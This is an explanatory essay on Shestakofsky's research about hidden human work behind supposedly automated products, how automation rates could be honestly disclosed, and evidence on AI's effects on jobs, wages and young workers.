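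If people also spent 40,000 hours labeling data before the app's release, that would be 2.4 minutes per use over the first million uses, and less than a second and a half over a hundred million. Developers will probably need more labels for the next version, but how many depends on what they want the model to learn, not on how many customers it has.

If the company advertised this app as working without people, the claim would be false, because 50 of every 1,000 customers get a person's work. If it then improved the software until nobody had to review anything, the same advertisement would be true, and customers would no longer be wrong about who was doing the job. The advertisement would still leave out the 40,000 hours of labeling, and Shestakofsky's argument that such workers deserve recognition applies to that omission.

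### What models finish alone

A model's performance is its own work even though people helped train it, just as a student's exam answers are the student's own. Present models do a lot without help. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finished tasks its researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share completed without human intervention rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

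The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when writing code for running and serving models. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, in an earlier set of OpenAI figures, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. These interventions are live work done by highly paid researchers.

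### What an accurate claim would disclose

OpenAI's figures are much more informative than Presto's were because they separate kinds of task and count only what the agents finished without intervention. A company that sells an automated product could likewise report the share of cases the product handles without a person, then explain what people do in the remaining cases and who those people are. This standard is an inference from the cases above, not something Shestakofsky has proposed, though it draws on his finding that customers usually cannot see the people involved.

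The share has to count help from everyone, wherever they work, or a company can repeat Presto's trick of counting only restaurant staff. It also needs a clear definition of success. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46 percent.

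Companies need to describe the work people do because even a small share of it can include the most dangerous cases, as the school bus shows. They also need to name the workers' employer and country and any qualifications that matter for the job. The public learned from a Senate hearing that some of Waymo's agents were in the Philippines, and Markey's office then objected that those agents need only a local driver's license. People had to know where the agents were before they could debate whether this makes the cars less safe.

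Companies may have good reasons to keep some details from competitors. But Saniger allegedly cited trade secrecy to hide an automation rate of zero, so outsiders can't learn anything about a product from that claim. A regulator could check the figures confidentially and publish a rounded automation rate.

Training work belongs in a separate statement about who prepared the model and on what terms. Including it in the automation rate would make every trained model look partly manual forever and hide the difference between Presto's first version and a system that takes orders without human help.

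In late 2023, Presto could have honestly described the human work behind its technology in two sentences: "At most restaurants using our own technology, workers abroad enter every order. In our newer pilot, they enter about 70 percent."

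## What the argument says about forecasts of job loss

### The debate Shestakofsky entered

During the 2010s, some economists and technologists predicted that software would soon put a large share of workers out of a job. Shestakofsky calls them discontinuity theorists because they expect the present wave of technology to end a long pattern in which machines eliminated some jobs and created others. Their best-known figure comes from the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerization within ten to twenty years. Frey and Osborne were estimating how many people do work that computers could take over, not how many will lose their jobs.

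Discontinuity theorists had a good reason to think that this time was different. Programmers used to have to spell out every step a computer took, and nobody can spell out how to recognize a chair, since some have four legs and some have none. With machine learning, programmers give the computer thousands of pictures that people have marked "chair" or "not chair," and it infers the pattern. Software could therefore learn many skills that people use but can't explain.

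Continuity theorists expect new technology to keep creating work for people. Shestakofsky finds the MIT economist David Autor's case for this view the most convincing. Autor doubted that software would soon handle tasks that need judgment, creativity or persuasion. He also pointed out that it is much easier to notice the jobs machines replace than the new jobs that appear around them.

Shestakofsky leaned toward continuity, but he complained that neither camp had studied the organizations where people build and use the software. He cited Stephen Barley's 1986 study of two hospital radiology departments that introduced CT scanners. The same technology changed people's roles differently in each department, depending on who had the technical expertise. A forecaster who knew only what the scanner could do would have predicted the same result for both departments and been wrong about at least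 one.

The complaint is fair, although a study of one company can't supply the economy-wide numbers that a forecast needs.

The two labels also combine questions that are worth separating. In a chart of the current debate for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil asks when AI will reliably complete many work tasks and, separately, how strong the forces creating new jobs are. Someone who expects very capable AI within a few years can still expect plenty of work for people.

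### Coal mines and power looms

In his 2017 policy brief, Shestakofsky gives four reasons why machines have not ended work so far. Machines usually need people to tend them, and they can't do everything. New jobs also appear, often in industries that nobody foresaw. Over 40 percent of American workers worked in agriculture at the start of the 20th century, and few people then could have guessed where their grandchildren would work. Finally, automation can make a product so much cheaper that producers need more workers to meet the demand.

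Shestakofsky takes an example from Raphael Samuel's work on Victorian mines, where steam pumps created manual work because workers had to haul the extra coal and prop up the longer tunnels. Samuel also found manufacturers who preferred workers to existing machines, which is very close to reverse substitution.

A machine creates work for people in neighboring tasks only while those tasks are beyond the machine or too expensive for it to do. A steam pump could not haul coal, but a language model that drafts a company's emails can also sort the replies, and the company can try it on other tasks. Samuel's history is therefore better evidence about single-purpose machines than about software that does many kinds of work.

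James Bessen, another economist on the continuity side, studied a case in which automation created more work in the same trade. Power looms did away with an estimated 98 percent of the labor in a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. The arithmetic is simple:

weaving jobs = yards of cloth × labor per yard

If labor per yard falls to 2 percent of its old level, output has to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers at work. Output must have grown even more, because cloth became so cheap that people bought more clothes and found new uses for it.

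Whether this happens again depends on how much demand rises when something gets cheaper. A company that halves the cost of processing its invoices, for example, will not receive twice as many invoices.

Requests to AllDone and the team that matched them both more than doubled over the first half of 2012. The team grew because demand did, as with Bessen's weavers, but nobody had automated the matching yet. Each request still took nearly as much labor as before, so the team's growth isn't evidence of what happens to jobs after automation.

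### Carter's dinner conversation

Over dinner, AllDone's president, Carter, explained what the company would do without cheap workers in the Philippines. It would automate matching and categorization, and it would stop proofreading and writing text for search engines. When Carter came to background checks, a colleague, Adam, interrupted to say that AllDone could already automate those with a script, but it was "just not worth it because Team Philippines is so cheap." Carter concluded that virtually all the team's work would disappear, and two people in San Francisco would answer customers' emails for minimum wage.

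This conversation explains better than anything else in Shestakofsky's research why the jobs existed, and it raises a problem for his prediction that human work will remain relevant. The jobs depended on human labor costing less than automation. At the Philippine team's average hours and pay, the 68 people who did the matching in mid-2012 cost about $4,200 a week (68 × 31 hours × $2), or $220,000 a year. That was cheaper for AllDone than using its engineers to automate the matching, since it had only four at the time and wanted them for other things.

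AI has since lowered the price of programming. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Yelp test, which AllDone gave to contractors so that an engineer would not have to learn a new tool, would be a small task for such an agent.

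Carter was imagining more expensive workers, not cheaper software. If wages rise, a company drops the tasks that are no longer worth paying for. With cheaper software, it can keep the proofreading and the background checks but have software do them instead of people. That is better for customers, but the workers lose their jobs in both cases.

Current models can also do nonroutine tasks such as gathering scattered contact details, but their effect on the phone work is harder to predict. Shestakofsky told Omnia during the pandemic that the more we live through digital tools, the more people we will need to explain how they work. A chatbot can now explain a price list patiently at any hour. It is less clear that one could have persuaded thousands of angry sellers to pay more, since some of them probably wanted a person to listen.

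### Reasoning that was "decades away"

In the 2017 brief, Shestakofsky wrote that computers able to "reason exactly as humans do" were probably decades away, if not longer. This may still be literally true, since a model can reach a good answer in a very different way from a person. But the 2017 view is out of date as a guide to which jobs are safe, because employers mostly care about the answer. By 2025, according to a study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, AI systems could match or outperform up to 47 percent of industry professionals on a set of economically valuable tasks.

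In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Most jobs contain both kinds of task, which is one reason a model can do much of a person's work without replacing the person.

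### Companies still have to decide

Shestakofsky's organizational argument has held up better. A company has to decide to use a technology and then rearrange people's work around it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They go on to ask whether drug testing could become faster too.

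A bottleneck of this kind delays job loss but may not prevent it. AllDone automated the matching once it had enough engineers and a record of past choices to train on. Many employees also start using AI before their employers ask them to. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), Autor estimated that at least half of workers already use AI in their jobs, many without their employer's knowledge. Someone who secretly uses AI to finish a report in half the time has not yet changed how many people the company hires, but that could change if a manager notices.

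The four relationships in Narayan and Shestakofsky's 2024 paper suggest why two companies with the same model might make different choices:

- **Finance and technology.** According to Marilyn Perkins's summary for Penn Today, Shestakofsky thinks investors often care more about a startup's short-term valuation than about whether it can last. Such a startup might hire people to grow quickly, as AllDone did, or cut them to look more automated.
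- **Monopoly and competition.** Many small AI companies build on the platforms of technology giants. If a giant raises its prices, automation that paid last year may stop paying.
- **Makers and adopters.** A hospital or a bank has rules and customers of its own, and an AI developer can't reorganize it from outside.
- **High-status and low-status workers.** A company may let its well-paid staff use AI for the interesting part of a job and send the checking to cheaper workers elsewhere.

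The examples of pricing, hospitals and checking are inferences from the framework, which is a guide to what researchers should examine, not a forecast.

Organizations can also cut jobs before the technology is ready. Shestakofsky told Penn that people's ideas about AI can influence their behavior regardless of what AI can do. A company that expects AI to handle its junior work next year may stop recruiting juniors this year, even if the AI turns out not to do that work well.

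### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed recent evidence on hiring comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. The August 2026 revision extends the records to June 2026. By then, employment in the exposed group was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, compared with about 15 percent lower in July 2025.

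The 19 percent gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. The figure compares two groups, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If each group started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 125, a 19 percent gap would leave the more exposed group at about 101, slightly larger than before.

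The study describes a pattern and does not prove that AI caused it. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article on the revision, reports the researchers' own cautions. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widespread. It is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. But in the 2025 version, the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of assisting the worker, which makes AI a more plausible cause.

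Shestakofsky listed Brynjolfsson among the discontinuity theorists. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

Another American study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no effect on unemployment. They used a national household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons, even when they counted people who wanted a job but did not qualify as officially unemployed.

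Both results can be true. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't counted in the exposed occupations in the payroll study, but isn't unemployed either.

Shestakofsky's fieldwork suggests a further difficulty with such figures. If an American company replaced a junior employee with software and two contractors in Manila, US payroll records would show one job lost in an exposed occupation but would not include the contractors. Researchers would need to look inside the company before concluding that software alone had replaced the employee.

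### More jobs can mean lower pay

Even an accurate forecast of the number of jobs can miss what happens to the people in them. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of clerk who did many routine tasks that computers could take over. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent while their employment grew 175 percent. Accounting work became more specialized, while inventory work became easier to get.

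Shestakofsky described a similar problem for the whole labor market in the 2017 brief. Computers were taking over clerical and factory tasks in the middle of the pay scale, while demand grew for professionals and even faster for low-wage work in food service, cleaning and health care. Displaced workers added to the many applicants for those low-wage jobs, and this held down pay. A bookkeeper who now cleans offices still has a job, so a forecast of no rise in unemployment would look correct.

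Workers who move into lower-paid jobs may also find it hard to move back up. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) report that workers' chances of moving into a better-paid occupation have fallen sharply, and argue that new technology affects long-term careers as well as current wages.

### Policies for the people displaced

In the 2017 brief, Shestakofsky mentions proposals to help people qualify for better jobs through more science and technology teaching in public schools, training throughout their working lives, and certificates that would let workers without a degree prove their skills. He also discusses a higher minimum wage, a larger tax credit for low earners, and a guaranteed minimum income. In the comments under his CASTAC essay, he added public spending to create jobs, and shorter workweeks so that people could share the work that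 remained.

Technical training looks like a less reliable answer than it did in 2017, since software engineering is now among the occupations most exposed to AI. A higher minimum wage would help cleaners and kitchen staff directly, but it would also change the comparison Carter made over dinner, because software becomes more attractive when workers are more expensive. The tax credit avoids this problem because it doesn't raise employers' costs, but only people with earnings can claim it. A guaranteed income would still help if there were far fewer jobs. One commenter on the essay doubted that Americans would support it, and asked who would organize to win it when unions had almost disappeared from private companies.

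None of these American policies would have reached AllDone's contractors in the Philippines.
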